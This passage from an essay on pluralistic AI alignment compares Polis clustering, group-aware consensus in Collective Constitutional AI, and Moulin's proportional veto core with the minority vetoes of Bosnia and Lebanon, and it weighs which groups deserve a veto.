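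GPT-4 turned the highest-ranked answers into 30 to 40 draft clauses, and the team picked 7 to 15 of them. Experts revised these, another 250 to 300 people commented on them, and 1,000 people voted on the result.

| Guidelines | Overall support | Lowest support in any segment | Segments with the lowest support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 75% | 70% | Women, Black people, non-religious people, and people with no education beyond high school |
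| Wars and conflicts | 81% | 75% | Religious people who are not Christian |
| Vaccine information | 78% | 72% | Republicans |

Vaccines divide Americans by party, so 72 percent support among Republicans is impressive. But the team used the same selection rule for all three sets of guidelines, and simple majority voting might have produced similar results. Expert revision and a second round of public comment could also have raised support.

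The final vote covered 19 segments by age, gender, religion, race, education and party, each drawn to contain at least 100 people. The racial segments were White, Black and Other. Only about 6 percent of the sample was Asian and 7 percent Hispanic, so neither group was large enough for its own segment. The average for Other could have hidden strong opposition among Asian participants. Unlike the label Others in Bosnia, this one did not bar anyone from office.

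### Polis and the groups it finds

Polis groups people who vote alike instead of using a list of groups. *Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021) describes this open-source software, which governments and civic groups have used in many countries. Participants write short statements and vote "Agree", "Disagree" or "Pass / Unsure" on other people's, but they can't reply to one another.

The software arranges the votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. It then reduces the table to two dimensions, so each participant becomes a point on a map, near others who voted similarly.

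A method called k-means divides the points into groups. It places a chosen number of centres on the map, assigns each person to the nearest one, moves each centre to the middle of its group, and repeats until the groups stop changing. Polis chooses the number of groups by comparing how close people are to their own group with how close they are to the next closest. K-means is simple and fairly predictable, but it can find only a limited range of patterns. *Opinion Groups*, an explanation by the Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit that runs Polis, acknowledges that there is no one right way to do this.

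The software groups participants by how they vote and does not collect information about their identities. A religious minority that votes like its neighbours on most statements will therefore not form its own group, even if it disagrees strongly about the one statement that concerns its religion.

### Collective Constitutional AI

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a non-profit, used Polis to write a constitution for an experimental model. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024), the paper on the experiment, reports a sample of 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region. The survey company's tools did not let the team balance the sample by race. The team admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because participants in earlier trials had submitted confused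 or irrelevant statements.

The researchers started the process with 21 statements of their own. Participants had to vote on at least 30 statements before they could add any. They contributed 1,127, of which 275 remained after moderation removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and requests that a constitution could not fulfil.

Polis divided the participants into two groups. The researchers then ranked the statements by group-aware consensus, which multiplies the groups' rates of agreement:

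*group-aware consensus = (agreement rate in Group A) × (agreement rate in Group B)*

With more groups, the formula multiplies more rates. The result is 1 if everyone agrees and 0 if any group has nobody who agrees. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, which uses another name for the same score, explains how to estimate each rate when few people have voted. The software adds one to the number of "Agree" votes and two to the total number of votes. If eight of ten voters agree, the rate is 9/12, or 75 percent, instead of 80. A "Pass / Unsure" vote adds to the total but not to the agreements, so it lowers the score as a "Disagree" does. Staying away has a similar effect in the first round of Bosnia's entity voting.

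The statements scored 0.64 on average, with a median of 0.70 and a range from 0.04 to 0.96. Huang and colleagues took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. They wanted the two to be similar in length so that the training method would work as usual. The last statement included scored 0.723, which became the effective cut-off. If Anthropic's constitution had been longer, the cut-off would have been lower. The researchers acknowledge this and say that there was no "true" reference point.

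If both groups agreed at the same rate, a statement needed about 85 percent agreement in each to meet the cut-off. Even if everyone in one group agreed, the statement failed unless at least 72.3 percent of the other group did too. Bosnia's entity voting requires support from only a third of the members from each entity.

The paper's picture of the groups shows 708 people in Group A and 386 in Group B, a total of 1,094, which is 92 more than the stated sample. Anthropic's blog post about the experiment, *Collective Constitutional AI*, has a version of the same picture, which according to its caption reflects the raw data, before the team removed invalid participants and comments. The extra 92 were probably people whose responses the team later discarded.

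The vote totals support this explanation. The paper reports 38,252 votes and an average of 34 per person, which implies about 1,125 people. With 1,002 people, the average would be about 38, so the reported average probably comes from the raw data too. The discrepancy has little effect on the scores, because the formula uses each group's rate of agreement and ignores its size.

### What the score kept out

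Two of the rejected statements concerned the balance between the individual and society. One put the common good above individual preferences and rights, while the other put personal responsibility and liberty above collective welfare. Neither had enough support in both groups. Both came from the researchers' 21 starting statements, not from participants.

Both statements were rejected, so the constitution contained no instruction on the subject, and the model had to handle such conflicts using its other principles and earlier training. A group that blocks a statement it dislikes may therefore still get the behaviour the statement called for.

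The score also favours statements that nobody minds. The final constitution's 75 principles included ones telling the model to choose the response with "the most good qualities" or the "most acceptable" response. These got through because nobody had a reason to object, but they give the model very little guidance. Other principles were more specific, such as one on being accessible to people with disabilities.

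Anthropic trained one model on the public's constitution and another on its own. The two performed about equally well in language and mathematics, and the public's model showed less bias in all nine social categories of a standard test. The experiment shows that a company can train a working model on rules that both groups accept. However, the researchers couldn't directly measure whether either model followed its constitution. They also didn't train a model on statements chosen by simple majority, so the experiment doesn't show that group-aware consensus produced the lower bias.

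The participants may not have disagreed much. Huang and colleagues measured how evenly each statement divided them, on a scale from 0 (unanimity) to 1 (an even split), and the median was 0.25. A more deeply divided population would be a harder test of the score.

### How the number of groups changes the result

Suppose 1,000 people vote on a statement and the software finds groups of 500, 400 and 100. In each of the first two groups, 95 percent agree, but in the smallest only 20 percent do. Overall, 875 people support the statement. Its group-aware consensus is 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.20, or 0.18, so it fails by a wide margin.

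If the software merges the last two groups, the new group has 500 members, of whom 380 + 20 = 400 agree, a rate of 80 percent. The score becomes 0.95 × 0.80, or 0.76, and the statement passes. Nobody has changed their vote, but the dissenters have lost their veto because the software no longer treats them as a separate group.

Adding groups has the opposite effect. If agreement is 89 percent in every group, a statement scores 0.79 with two groups and passes, but scores 0.70 with three and fails. With five groups, each would need almost 94 percent agreement for the statement to pass.

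This arithmetic assumes that the cut-off stays at 0.723. In the Anthropic experiment, the researchers filled a fixed number of places from the top of the ranking, so a third group would probably have lowered the cut-off along with the scores. A statement that every group liked equally might then have kept its place. The statement that the 100 people opposed would still have fallen in the ranking, because the third group would have lowered its score much more than the scores of most other statements.

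Having more groups doesn't lower max-min bridging agreement in the same way. If ten groups each agree at 89 percent, the score is still 89 percent. But dividing a group can never raise the lowest rate, because at least one part will have an agreement rate no higher than the whole group's. The 100 dissenters again have a veto only if somebody counts them as a separate group.

Konya and colleagues recognised that their score ignores a segment's size and depends entirely on the least agreeable one. They proposed a more flexible formula that takes a weighted average of the segments' rates of agreement. Each segment's weight is:

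*weight = e^(α(b − a)) × s^β*

In this formula, *a* is the segment's rate of agreement, *b* is the lowest rate in any segment, and *s* is the segment's share of the population. A higher α gives more weight to the segments that agree least, while a higher β gives more weight to large segments. With α at 0 and β at 1, the result is the share of all participants who agree. As α rises towards infinity, the result approaches *b*. A developer can move gradually from majority rule to a veto by raising α.

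The statement with 875 supporters gets very different scores under these rules:

| Scoring rule | Three groups | Last two groups merged |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all participants (α = 0, β = 1) | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Groups weighted by the square root of their size (α = 0, β = ½) | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Simple average of the groups (α = 0, β = 0) | 0.70 | 0.88 |
| Lowest group's rate (max-min) | 0.20 | 0.80 |
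| Product of the groups' rates (group-aware consensus) | 0.18 | 0.76 |

Only the first rule gives the same result after the merger, and it gives the dissenters no special protection. The more a score protects a small group, the more its result depends on whether the software or the researchers recognise that group. The proportional veto core avoids this problem by giving blocking power to any large enough coalition, whether or not anyone has identified it as a group.

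### What has followed since

CIP later used group-aware consensus with smaller communities. CIP's *Community Models* describes three of them: Sri Lankan journalists, Nigerian digital influencers, and an organisation of people returning to society after long prison terms. Each wrote its own constitution through Polis. The system checked each draft answer against the community's constitution and revised it before showing it to the user, so CIP didn't have to train a new model for each community.

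The former prisoners had their own constitution, so they didn't need to block anyone else's. In consociational terms, this is closer to self-rule than to a veto. They wanted a model that would always put legal counsel ahead of a parole officer, since confiding in the wrong person could send them back to prison. A national sample might never have proposed this rule.

All three communities finished their constitutions, but their members then rarely used the models. CIP concluded that people can already get what they want from a personal chatbot by telling it what they need. It now recommends collective rules for systems that individuals can't adjust, such as a school district's AI tutors or a hospital's triage software. A group's veto would also matter more there, because a patient can't get around the hospital's rules by writing a different prompt.

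CIP also found that people easily agree on values such as fairness but have more trouble deciding what these mean in practice. In *Computing consensus*, Connor (2026) makes the more fundamental criticism that Polis creates "illusions of consensus". Connor quotes the leader of a Dutch civic association that tried Polis once and gave it up. His members saw no connection between the statements the software presented as the group's consensus, and he thought real consensus required people to talk to one another.

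One user's disappointment is weak evidence about software that many governments have used, but the user is right to distinguish two meanings of consensus. Group-aware consensus shows only that people in every group clicked "Agree" on the same sentence. They may not have discussed it or understood it in the same way, and they may not accept what follows from it. Bosnia's politicians, by contrast, know which bill they are voting on and can negotiate changes before the second round.

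### Could these methods freeze identities?

Polis clusters lack most of the features that are said to harden identities in Bosnia and Lebanon. A cluster has no reserved seats, ministries or jobs to distribute, and no politician can build a career by leading it. The software computes new groups for each set of votes, so a person could belong to one group in a survey about AI and a different one in a survey about housing. Polis normally shows participants which group they resemble, and some might begin to identify with it, but a group that exists for one survey has little chance to become a lasting identity.

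Demographic segments last longer, because the same labels appear in survey after survey. But Konya and colleagues counted each participant under six headings at once. A Black Republican woman affected the results for all three groups, whereas a delegate in Bosnia's House of Peoples belongs to only one caucus. No single label decided how her vote counted, and, as with the clusters, she gained nothing by campaigning for one group.

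The greater risk is that researchers or models will treat a group as more uniform than it is. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate AI responses to prompts about gender. Men rated the responses 18 percent less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44 percent higher for emotional awareness than White participants did.

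But people within each group disagreed a great deal. The researchers measured agreement about toxicity on a scale where 1 means complete agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Conservatives scored 0.33, White participants 0.35, men and women 0.38 each, liberals 0.39 and Black participants 0.44. Some of this disagreement may have come from carelessness or confusion, since each person rated only five responses. Even so, a developer who knew only that someone was conservative could not predict that person's rating with much confidence.

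When the team trained models on every rating, toxicity fell about 53 percent more than when it replaced the ratings of each response with the majority's choice. The models had at most 14 billion parameters, so the size of the effect may differ in larger ones.

Simulated participants could make the problem worse. Replacing a divided group with a single simulated "typical member" makes the group count as unanimous, which can remove a veto or create one. Suppose two groups agree with a statement at rates of 95 and 60 percent. The product is 0.57, so the statement fails the 0.723 cut-off. If a developer replaces the second group with a typical member who agrees, that group's rate becomes 100 percent and the statement passes with 0.95. If only 45 percent of the second group had agreed, the typical member would presumably disagree, and the score would fall to zero.

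Current models may be prone to this. Ali and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Zhang and others, which found that the preferences of 21 leading models varied significantly less than those of 15,000 people in five countries.

More careful prompting can help models predict people's views. *Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had models predict how people in 131 countries would answer survey questions. Its method divides each country's population by characteristics such as age, gender, religion and education, then generates several different viewpoints for each group. An earlier method produced only one set of predicted answers for each broad community. The new method's predictions were between 8.4 and 26.4 percent closer to the real answers, depending on the model and the questions. The two methods also define their groups differently, so some of the improvement may have come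 from that rather than from allowing for variety within a group.

In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works available by October 2026, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) warn that dividing people into ever smaller groups leaves fewer real people to learn from in each group, and that a model may exaggerate the differences between groups. In their hypothetical example, 80 percent of one group and 20 percent of another, equally large group prefer an option. A model that swaps the two figures still correctly predicts that 50 percent of the whole population prefers it, so a developer who checked only the total would not notice that the model had misrepresented both groups.

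None of these studies measured whether AI procedures change how people see themselves, so they are not evidence of ossification. They show that a procedure can rely on a simplified picture of a group even if its members' identities stay as varied as before. That picture might eventually influence how people see themselves if a popular model gave every Catholic the answer it associated with Catholics. Testing this would require following users over time.

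### Soft vetoes

The scores described here are soft vetoes. They help developers choose rules but, unlike constitutional powers, are not binding. Anthropic could have included a statement that Group B rejected, or left out one that both groups liked. Konya's team chose the clauses for its guidelines from the longer list of drafts.

Developers also make decisions before any group can object. CIP alone moderated the statements in the Anthropic experiment and removed about three-quarters of them. Most of those were probably duplicates or unusable, but some decisions required judgment, such as rejecting a proposal to keep AI from people with criminal records. Participants could not appeal, whereas delegates who invoke the vital interest veto in Bosnia can defend it in court. The members of Group B have no delegates and may not know that their group exists.

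One benefit is that no party speaks for a cluster of survey participants, so a statement fails because of how the cluster's members voted rather than because a leader wanted something in return. In Northern Ireland, by contrast, the Democratic Unionist Party could use the unionist community's veto for its own programme.

Revel and Pénigaud (2025), in *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements*, think that such methods should guide decisions without binding anyone. They argue that a population has no single will for software to discover, and that every result depends partly on how the designers set up the process. They compare the results to a compass, which shows a direction but doesn't prescribe a route. The example of the 100 dissenters supports their view, because if the score were binding, whoever chose the number of groups would have real power over the outcome.

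But a minority that distrusts the developer gains little from a protection that the developer can drop. Anthropic published its data, code and main judgment calls, so outsiders can at least check what it did. The team wrote its moderation criteria before the vote and could have fixed the cut-off then too, but it arrived at the figure of 0.723 only afterwards. A developer who announces the grouping method and cut-off beforehand still has the final say, but can't quietly change either one to get a favoured rule through.

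## Vetoes open to any large enough coalition

In the example of 1,000 voters and a divided group of 100, the dissenters could block a statement only if the software counted them as a separate group. A rule can avoid this problem by recognising no groups and letting any large enough set of people block an option if they agree. The economist Hervé Moulin worked out such a rule in 1981, and researchers adapted it to AI in 2026.

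### How a coalition blocks an option

The idea began with vetoes for individual voters. *Computing the proportional veto core* (Ianovski and Kondratev, 2020) describes a procedure from 1978 in which each voter proposes an option and the status quo is added to the list. The voters then take turns striking out the remaining option they like least. Since there is one more option than there are voters, exactly one is left, and no voter ranks it last.

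Moulin (1981), in *The proportional veto principle*, extended this power from individuals to coalitions. Every voter ranks all the options. A coalition T, drawn from n voters, blocks an option if all its members prefer the same set of other options to it, and that set makes up more than this fraction of the whole list:

*1 − |T| / n*

Here |T| is the number of people in the coalition. The options that no coalition blocks form the proportional veto core.

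Suppose there are ten options and 30 percent of the voters agree on which two are the worst. To block an option, these voters must all prefer more than 70 percent of the list, or at least eight options, to it. They prefer the other eight options to each of their worst two, so they can block both. They can't block their third worst, because only seven options rank above it, which is exactly 70 percent. In general, a united coalition T among n voters can block its worst ⌈m × |T| / n⌉ − 1 of the m options, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.

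The requirement has to be "more than" 70 percent. If exactly 10 percent of the voters could block one option in ten, ten groups of that size could each block a different option, and none would remain.

Ianovski and Kondratev give an example with 100 voters and three options. Sixty rank them A, B, C and forty rank them B, C, A. Majority rule picks A. Under Moulin's rule, the forty can block A, and everyone together can block C because they all prefer B, so only B is left. Whether B is the better choice depends on the decision. The two researchers see a strong case for A if the options are presidents, since B would face constant opposition from 60 percent of the public. But if the options are settlements of an armed conflict, A is unlikely to stop the violence.

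Four Serb delegates in Bosnia's upper house can reject every bill and keep the existing law, whereas a coalition under Moulin's rule can block only some of the options on a list, so one of them always passes. The status quo survives only if it is on the list and nobody blocks it. The rule also gives a minority no protection in a yes-or-no vote, because blocking either option takes more than half of the voters, as under majority rule. It could have helped a minority with the vaccine laws of 2021 only if parliament had been choosing among several versions.

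### Why some option always survives

Ianovski and Kondratev also give an example with four voters and five options. If the voters strike out their worst remaining option in turn, this happens:

| Voter | Ranking, best to worst | Strikes out | Options left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | E, B, C, D, A | A | B, C, D, E |
| 2 | B, E, C, D, A | D | B, C, E |
| 3 | D, B, E, C, A | C | B, E |
| 4 | A, C, D, E, B | B | E |

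Three voters ranked B first or second, but the fourth ranked it last, and a single voter out of four can block one of five options.

No coalition can block E. Suppose three of the four voters want to. Each of them struck out an option while E was still on the list, so each removed something they liked less than E. That rules out those three options and E, so at most one option, or 20 percent of the list, is left that all three could prefer to E. To block E, a coalition of three-quarters of the voters would have to prefer more than 25 percent of the list to it. The same argument works for a coalition of any size, so whatever survives the striking out is in the core.

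When the numbers of voters and options don't fit this pattern, Moulin's method makes copies of both, and the copied voters take turns vetoing copied options. The order of turns can change the winner. Ianovski and Kondratev avoid this by having everyone act at once, in a procedure they call veto by consumption. Each voter "eats" their lowest-ranked option at the same speed and moves up to the next when it is gone. They also found a fast way to test whether an option is in the core without checking every coalition, of which 100 voters can form more than 10³⁰.

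The core often contains several options. If many voters rank a few options at random, the core contains about half of them on average, so a second rule is needed to choose from the core.

Protecting minorities can also leave everyone else worse off. Kizilkaya and Kempe (2025), in *k-Approval Veto*, treat each voter's dissatisfaction with an option as a distance and compare each option's total with that of the best option. In the worst case, an option in the core produces 2m − 1 times as much dissatisfaction as the best one, where m is the number of options. With ten options that is 19 times, whereas the best possible voting rule never exceeds three times. Real votes are unlikely to come close to the worst case, but the majority clearly gets a weaker guarantee.

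### What Bosnia's Others could block

Under Moulin's rule, the Others, who made up 3.7 percent of Bosnia's population in 2013, could block none of ten options and three of a hundred if they all agreed. They would need a list of at least 28 options to block one. Croats, at 15 percent, could block one option in ten, and Serbs, at 31 percent, could block three. Bosnia's constitution gives Croats and Serbs the same vital interest veto and gives the Others none, so a switch to Moulin's rule would help the Others slightly and greatly weaken the Croats' veto.

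The Others might not use even this small power, because they have mainly their exclusion in common and do not rank the options alike. To block one of a hundred options together, they would all have to prefer the same 97 options to it. A third of them could block an option if everyone in that third ranked it last, and voters from the three main peoples could join them. But on most subjects there is no reason to expect the Others to rank the same option last.

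A version for approval ballots requires less agreement. In *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots* (2025), Halpern, Procaccia and Suksompong have voters mark each option as acceptable or not. Members of a coalition must all reject the option they want to block, and each must accept a large enough share of the list, but they don't have to accept the same options. With a hundred options, the Others could block one that they all rejected if each of them accepted at least 97. That would suit people who object to the same option but have little else in common. However, someone who rejects ten options would not count toward a coalition this small.

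The same relaxation doesn't work for rankings. If one voter ranks three options A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A, each voter rules out their last choice. Both also rank B second to last, and the relaxed rule would let them block it together even though they disagree about what is better, leaving no options. Moulin's requirement of a shared set of better options prevents this.

### Choosing a common-ground statement

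*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) uses the core to choose among statements that a language model writes. It starts from the Habermas machine, a 2024 system that drafts statements from participants' opinions in a discussion and picks a winner by the Schulze voting rule. This rule can let a slim majority override everyone else. Suppose a model produces 99 neutral statements, which voters regard as interchangeable, and one that insults a minority. If a slight majority prefers the insult, it wins. Under Moulin's rule, any minority larger than 1 percent can block it by ranking it last.

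The researchers contrast this with the scores that Polis and similar platforms use, which require high approval in every group the platform recognises. The core protects all subsets of voters, not just prespecified groups. In the example of the 1,000 voters, 80 of the 100 people in the smallest group disagreed with the statement. If those 80 agreed on which statements were worst, they could block seven of a hundred statements, whether or not the software merged their group with another. If the 45 people who disagreed in the larger groups joined them, all 125 could block twelve, whereas group-aware consensus never adds up dissenters from different groups.

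A language model can write endless statements, so nobody can rank them all. The researchers' method takes a sample of statements and removes the one that a randomly chosen voter likes least. It repeats this with other random voters until one statement is left. The sample size depends on how much error the organiser will accept, not on population size. Halving the error takes roughly four times as many statements.

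The team measures a statement by the smallest margin of error at which no coalition blocks it. With a margin of five percentage points, 30 percent of the voters could block a statement only if they preferred more than 75 percent of the statements to it, rather than more than 70 percent. A statement in the core has a margin of zero.

The main experiments used no human voters. OpenAI's gpt-5-mini wrote a statement for each of 100 personas based on US census data, then ranked all 100 statements as each persona would. The researchers repeated this ten times for each of six topics. They applied the voting rules to only 20 voters and 20 statements, then checked the winner against the full hundred.

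Veto by consumption had an average margin of 0.14 points or less on every topic. On abortion, the Schulze rule averaged 1.1 points, and choosing the statement with the most first places averaged 8.7, which was worse than choosing at random. The researchers also asked a model to write a common-ground statement itself, with varying amounts of information. They then repeated the test with an electorate made up only of conservative personas:

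| How the abortion statement was chosen | Margin, all personas | Margin, conservatives only |
|---|---|---|
| Veto by consumption | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Model told only the topic | 1.0 | 27.8 |
| Model given 20 statements | 0.6 | 23.1 |
| Model given the statements and voters' rankings | 0.3 | 19.8 |
| Model given descriptions of the voters | 0.3 | 10.7 |
| Random statement | 6.1 | 17.5 |

The model did well for a broad population and badly for one that leaned to one side. Even when given the conservatives' own rankings, it wrote statements that did worse than a random choice. Abortion was an extreme case. On healthcare, the model that knew only the topic had a margin of 0.5 points among conservatives. Still, a developer who asks a model to guess what a community would accept could be badly wrong without noticing.

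The success of veto by consumption is less surprising, since it is designed to find options in the core and the margin measures distance from the core. The experiment adds evidence that 20 voters and 20 statements can be enough. It can't show that real people would accept the result, because one model wrote the statements and supplied the rankings, and simulated people tend to disagree less than real ones. The researchers also found that when they asked a model to rank too many statements at once, it gave nearly the same answer for very different personas. They reduced the problem by having it pick the ten best and ten worst at a time. The standard voting rules came out in the same order on human votes from sources such as Polish local elections and the Eurovision Song Contest, which gives some reassurance.

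### Deciding what is acceptable

An AI developer may want to know which behaviours are acceptable rather than which one is best. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) studies this question and allows the set of acceptable behaviours to include every option on the list or none.

The ordinary core is unsuitable here because it can select an option that everyone rejects. Halpern and colleagues give an example with three voters and four options. One voter accepts B and C, another B and D, and the third C and D. All three reject A, but each ranks it third, above the other option they reject. Each voter blocks their last choice, which removes B, C and D and leaves only A.

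Dong and colleagues therefore ask voters to rank the options and say which ones they accept. In their Disapproval Veto Core, a coalition can block an option only if it meets Moulin's requirement and every member rejects that option. This stops people from helping to block something they find acceptable. The surviving options may still be unpopular, because people who reject an option for different reasons may not agree on what is better.

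The Approval-Weighted Veto Core fixes this by making unpopular options easier to block. It divides the size of the coalition by the number of people who accept the option instead of by the number of all voters. With 100 voters, the two versions compare as follows:

| Voters who accept the option | Size of the coalition against it | Share of options it must prefer: Disapproval Veto Core | Share of options it must prefer: Approval-Weighted Veto Core |
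|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 10 | More than 90% | More than 89% |
| 60 | 30 | More than 70% | More than 50% |
| 45 | 55 | More than 45% | No requirement |

A small minority facing a popular option has almost the same power under both versions. Under the approval-weighted version, once more people reject an option than accept it, those who reject it can block it without agreeing on anything better. This version therefore combines a minority veto with a majority requirement.

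The researchers tested these rules on five datasets. They counted how often simple majority approval let through an option that a coalition could block under the Disapproval Veto Core, and how often the core let through an option that fewer than half the voters accepted.

| Dataset | Votes | Who chose, and among what | Majority approval failed a minority | Disapproval Veto Core lacked a majority |
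|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoVal | 319 | Annotators, four AI answers to an ethical prompt | 50 | 52 |
| Synthetic | 600 | 50 simulated voters, five options | 115 | 347 |
| Political | 9 | Survey respondents, election candidates | 0 | 9 |
| Kidney | 60 | 301 people, 100 imaginary transplant patients | 37 | 60 |
| Moral Machine | 60 | 137 countries, 100 policies for self-driving cars | 0 | 60 |

The Approval-Weighted Veto Core had no failures of either kind because its design rules them out, so the simpler rules' failure rates are the useful finding. On CoVal, which OpenAI published and which is the closest to a real AI procedure, each of the simpler rules failed on about 16 percent of prompts, excluding those where nobody rejected any answer. The approval-weighted version accepted about as many options as majority approval did, so protecting minorities did not make it much stricter overall.

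For 175 of the CoVal prompts, at least one answer was acceptable to everybody, but for 132 of them the approval-weighted version also let through an answer that somebody rejected. An extra step can prevent this by comparing the remaining options with one another and dropping any that is clearly worse.

An AI constitution adds a difficulty because it contains many rules and everyone has to live with all of them. *Veto Proportionality in Multiwinner Voting with Ranked Preferences* (Aziz, Guo and Lederer, 2026) extends Moulin's idea to sets of options, using the example of a university department that adopts ten binding guidelines. Suppose a group has to choose two rules out of five, and just over half of its members prefer both rules in one pair to both rules in another. Those members can veto a code that includes both of the rules they like less.

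Such a set always exists, and a developer can build one by choosing a rule from the core, taking it off the list and repeating. Checking a finished set against every possible coalition is harder, because no fast general method is known. But a computer can quickly check whether the set is unfair to one particular group of voters. So people who suspect a developer has ignored them could test their complaint, as long as the developer publishes the rankings.

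### Does this avoid ossification?

Moulin's rule removes much of what critics blame for freezing identities in Bosnia and Lebanon. It has no list of groups that could become outdated, and voters don't have to declare who they are. Alex Langer could have used this veto in South Tyrol without calling himself German, Italian or Ladin. A coalition lasts only as long as its members share an objection, so a person can join one coalition to block one option and a different coalition to block the next. A community's blocking power also changes with its numbers, without a constitutional amendment.

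But identities can harden without a rule that names them. Chewas and Tumbukas became rivals in Malawi because each group was large enough to be useful to politicians, and Moulin's rule also rewards size, as well as unity. Bosnia's Serbs could block three options out of ten if they all had the same worst options, but if they split into two equal camps that objected to different things, each camp could block only one. A party leader would therefore have a reason to keep them together, which would be easier in a community with its own parties and media than among scattered individuals. The danger is much smaller in a one-off survey about AI, where the participants are strangers and have no leader. Neither Chooi's team nor Dong's studied how people see themselves, so there is no direct evidence on whether Moulin's rule hardens identities.

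A rule that names no groups still depends on who counts as a voter. In the Moral Machine data, Dong and colleagues treated each country as one voter, using an average of its people's answers about self-driving cars. A small country had as much blocking power as a huge one, and a minority within a country had none of its own. They also left out countries with fewer than 1,000 complete responses. They were only testing a method, but a developer who set policy this way would be giving vetoes to states, which are named groups. Lebanon's 1932 census raised a similar problem over whether to count emigrants.

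Whoever writes the options has even more influence. A minority of 10 percent can easily block one insulting statement among a hundred, but if fifty of them are insulting, the minority can block only nine. Someone who wants a disliked option to survive can add copies of it with slightly different wording. *Cloning in Elections* (2014) proves that a simpler rule, under which the option with the fewest last places wins, is extremely vulnerable to this tactic, because with enough copies at least one is nobody's last choice. The designers of the Habermas machine chose the Schulze rule because it resists exact copies, but it gives minorities no comparable veto.

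A coalition's power to block an answer also depends on how many answers are listed. CoVal offers four answers to each prompt, so under the Disapproval Veto Core a coalition can be sure of blocking its worst answer only if it includes more than a quarter of the annotators. Few ethnic or religious minorities are that large. A longer list would help them only if the extra answers included better ones for them.

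Chooi and colleagues accept that the source of the statements must be broadly acceptable to the voters. In their experiments, each statement came from a persona, so a group's share of the statements roughly matched its share of the population. This is a sensible safeguard against flooding the list, but it relies on the model to portray each group accurately. A veto also can't add a missing option, so if no statement expresses what a minority wants, its members can only remove the worst of what others proposed.

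Moulin's rule gives a community that has suffered expulsion or massacre the same power as any other coalition of its size. *Regularizing the Veto Core* (Rossi, 2026) analyses a general version in which voters can have different weights, which would allow exceptions. If each of Bosnia's Others counted three times, they would hold just over 10 percent of the total weight and could block one option in ten. But somebody would have to decide who deserved the extra weight and check who qualified for it, which would make the Others a named group.

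## Which groups an AI procedure should recognise

Any veto that an AI developer gives to a group would need a justification, as would counting each of Bosnia's Others three times. There are five main grounds. A group might get a veto because a decision affects it more than other people, because it expects to lose every vote, because it has suffered serious wrongs or is still vulnerable, because it could make the whole arrangement fail, or because its members share a firm objection. These grounds often favour different groups, so a developer has to choose among them before drawing up a list of groups.

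### Five grounds for a veto

Most people would agree that those affected by a decision should have a say in it. The political theorist Robert Goodin (2011) takes this idea further in *Democratically Binding*, arguing that a democracy should include everyone who would probably be affected by any possible decision on any possible agenda. Since that covers nearly everybody, his ideal electorate is the whole world.

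Some writers on AI start from a similar assumption. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) assumes a population of everyone an AI system will affect, then discusses how to sample from it or let it elect representatives. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) also counts everyone affected as a stakeholder, which can mean the general public.

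This is an argument for giving people a vote, but to claim a veto, a group would have to show that a decision affects it much more than others. The political theorist Iris Young made this kind of claim for oppressed groups, proposing that women have a veto over policy on reproductive rights and American Indians a veto over the use of reservation land. By the same reasoning, Roma in Bosnia could have blocked a law on Roma housing but not the vaccine bills. In Lebanon, couples who want a civil marriage, and at present go to Cyprus for one, would have a strong claim to a veto over marriage law.

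But being affected by a decision doesn't always entitle people even to a vote. The philosopher Laura Valentini, in *Who Should Decide?* (2024), cites Robert Nozick's example of rejected suitors, who may care deeply about whom someone marries but have no right to take part in the decision. Job candidates don't vote on who gets hired either. Valentini suggests that how a decision affects people often matters more to how it is made than to who makes it. A developer could therefore study how a rule would affect a group without letting the group block it.

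The usual argument for vetoes in divided societies is that a minority might otherwise always be outvoted, and O'Flynn and Russell rely on it in *Veto Rights in Power-Sharing Democracies*. Goodin also accepts that a democracy may require more than a simple majority to protect an entrenched minority. In Bosnia, this argument supports vetoes for the Serbs and Croats, but it supports one for the much smaller Others even more. It is weaker in Lebanon, where no single confession has a majority. Christians and Muslims hold 64 seats each, so neither half of parliament can outvote the other if all deputies vote.

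A group can also lose every vote because few people like its ideas. A party that wants to abolish all taxes isn't treated unjustly when it keeps losing. A developer can at least check for persistent losers, because a survey about a model may include hundreds of statements. If the same people lose on nearly all of them, giving more weight to disappointed voters might help them more than a veto, which can't get their own proposals adopted.

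Past wrongs and present vulnerability give a group a different kind of claim. Young wanted special representation only for oppressed or disadvantaged groups, because privileged groups are already heard. The philosopher Will Kymlicka argues that cultural minorities may need special rights to be treated equally, because a state must run its schools and courts in some language, usually the majority's. A model trained mostly on text from a few large cultures could put other cultures at a similar disadvantage.

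*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of reasoning to military and surveillance uses of AI. It proposes committees that could stop the transfer or deployment of research when they identify a credible risk, such as surveillance aimed at a marginalised group. On committees that deal with surveillance, representatives of the surveilled communities would have as much power as the technical experts.

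In Bosnia, Roma and Jews would have had strong claims on this ground, since both had suffered mass murder in the Second World War. Bosniaks would also have had a strong claim after the war of the 1990s, although they were the largest group and the least likely to be outvoted. In Lebanon before the civil war, the Shia, who were generally poorer, would have had a stronger claim than the Maronites, who held the presidency.

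The difficulty is that somebody has to speak for the group. Phillips distinguishes four meanings of essentialism in *What's wrong with essentialism?* One is attributing the same characteristics to everyone in a category, and another is invoking a collectivity such as "women" as if it were unified. A veto for "women" or "Muslims" could involve both.

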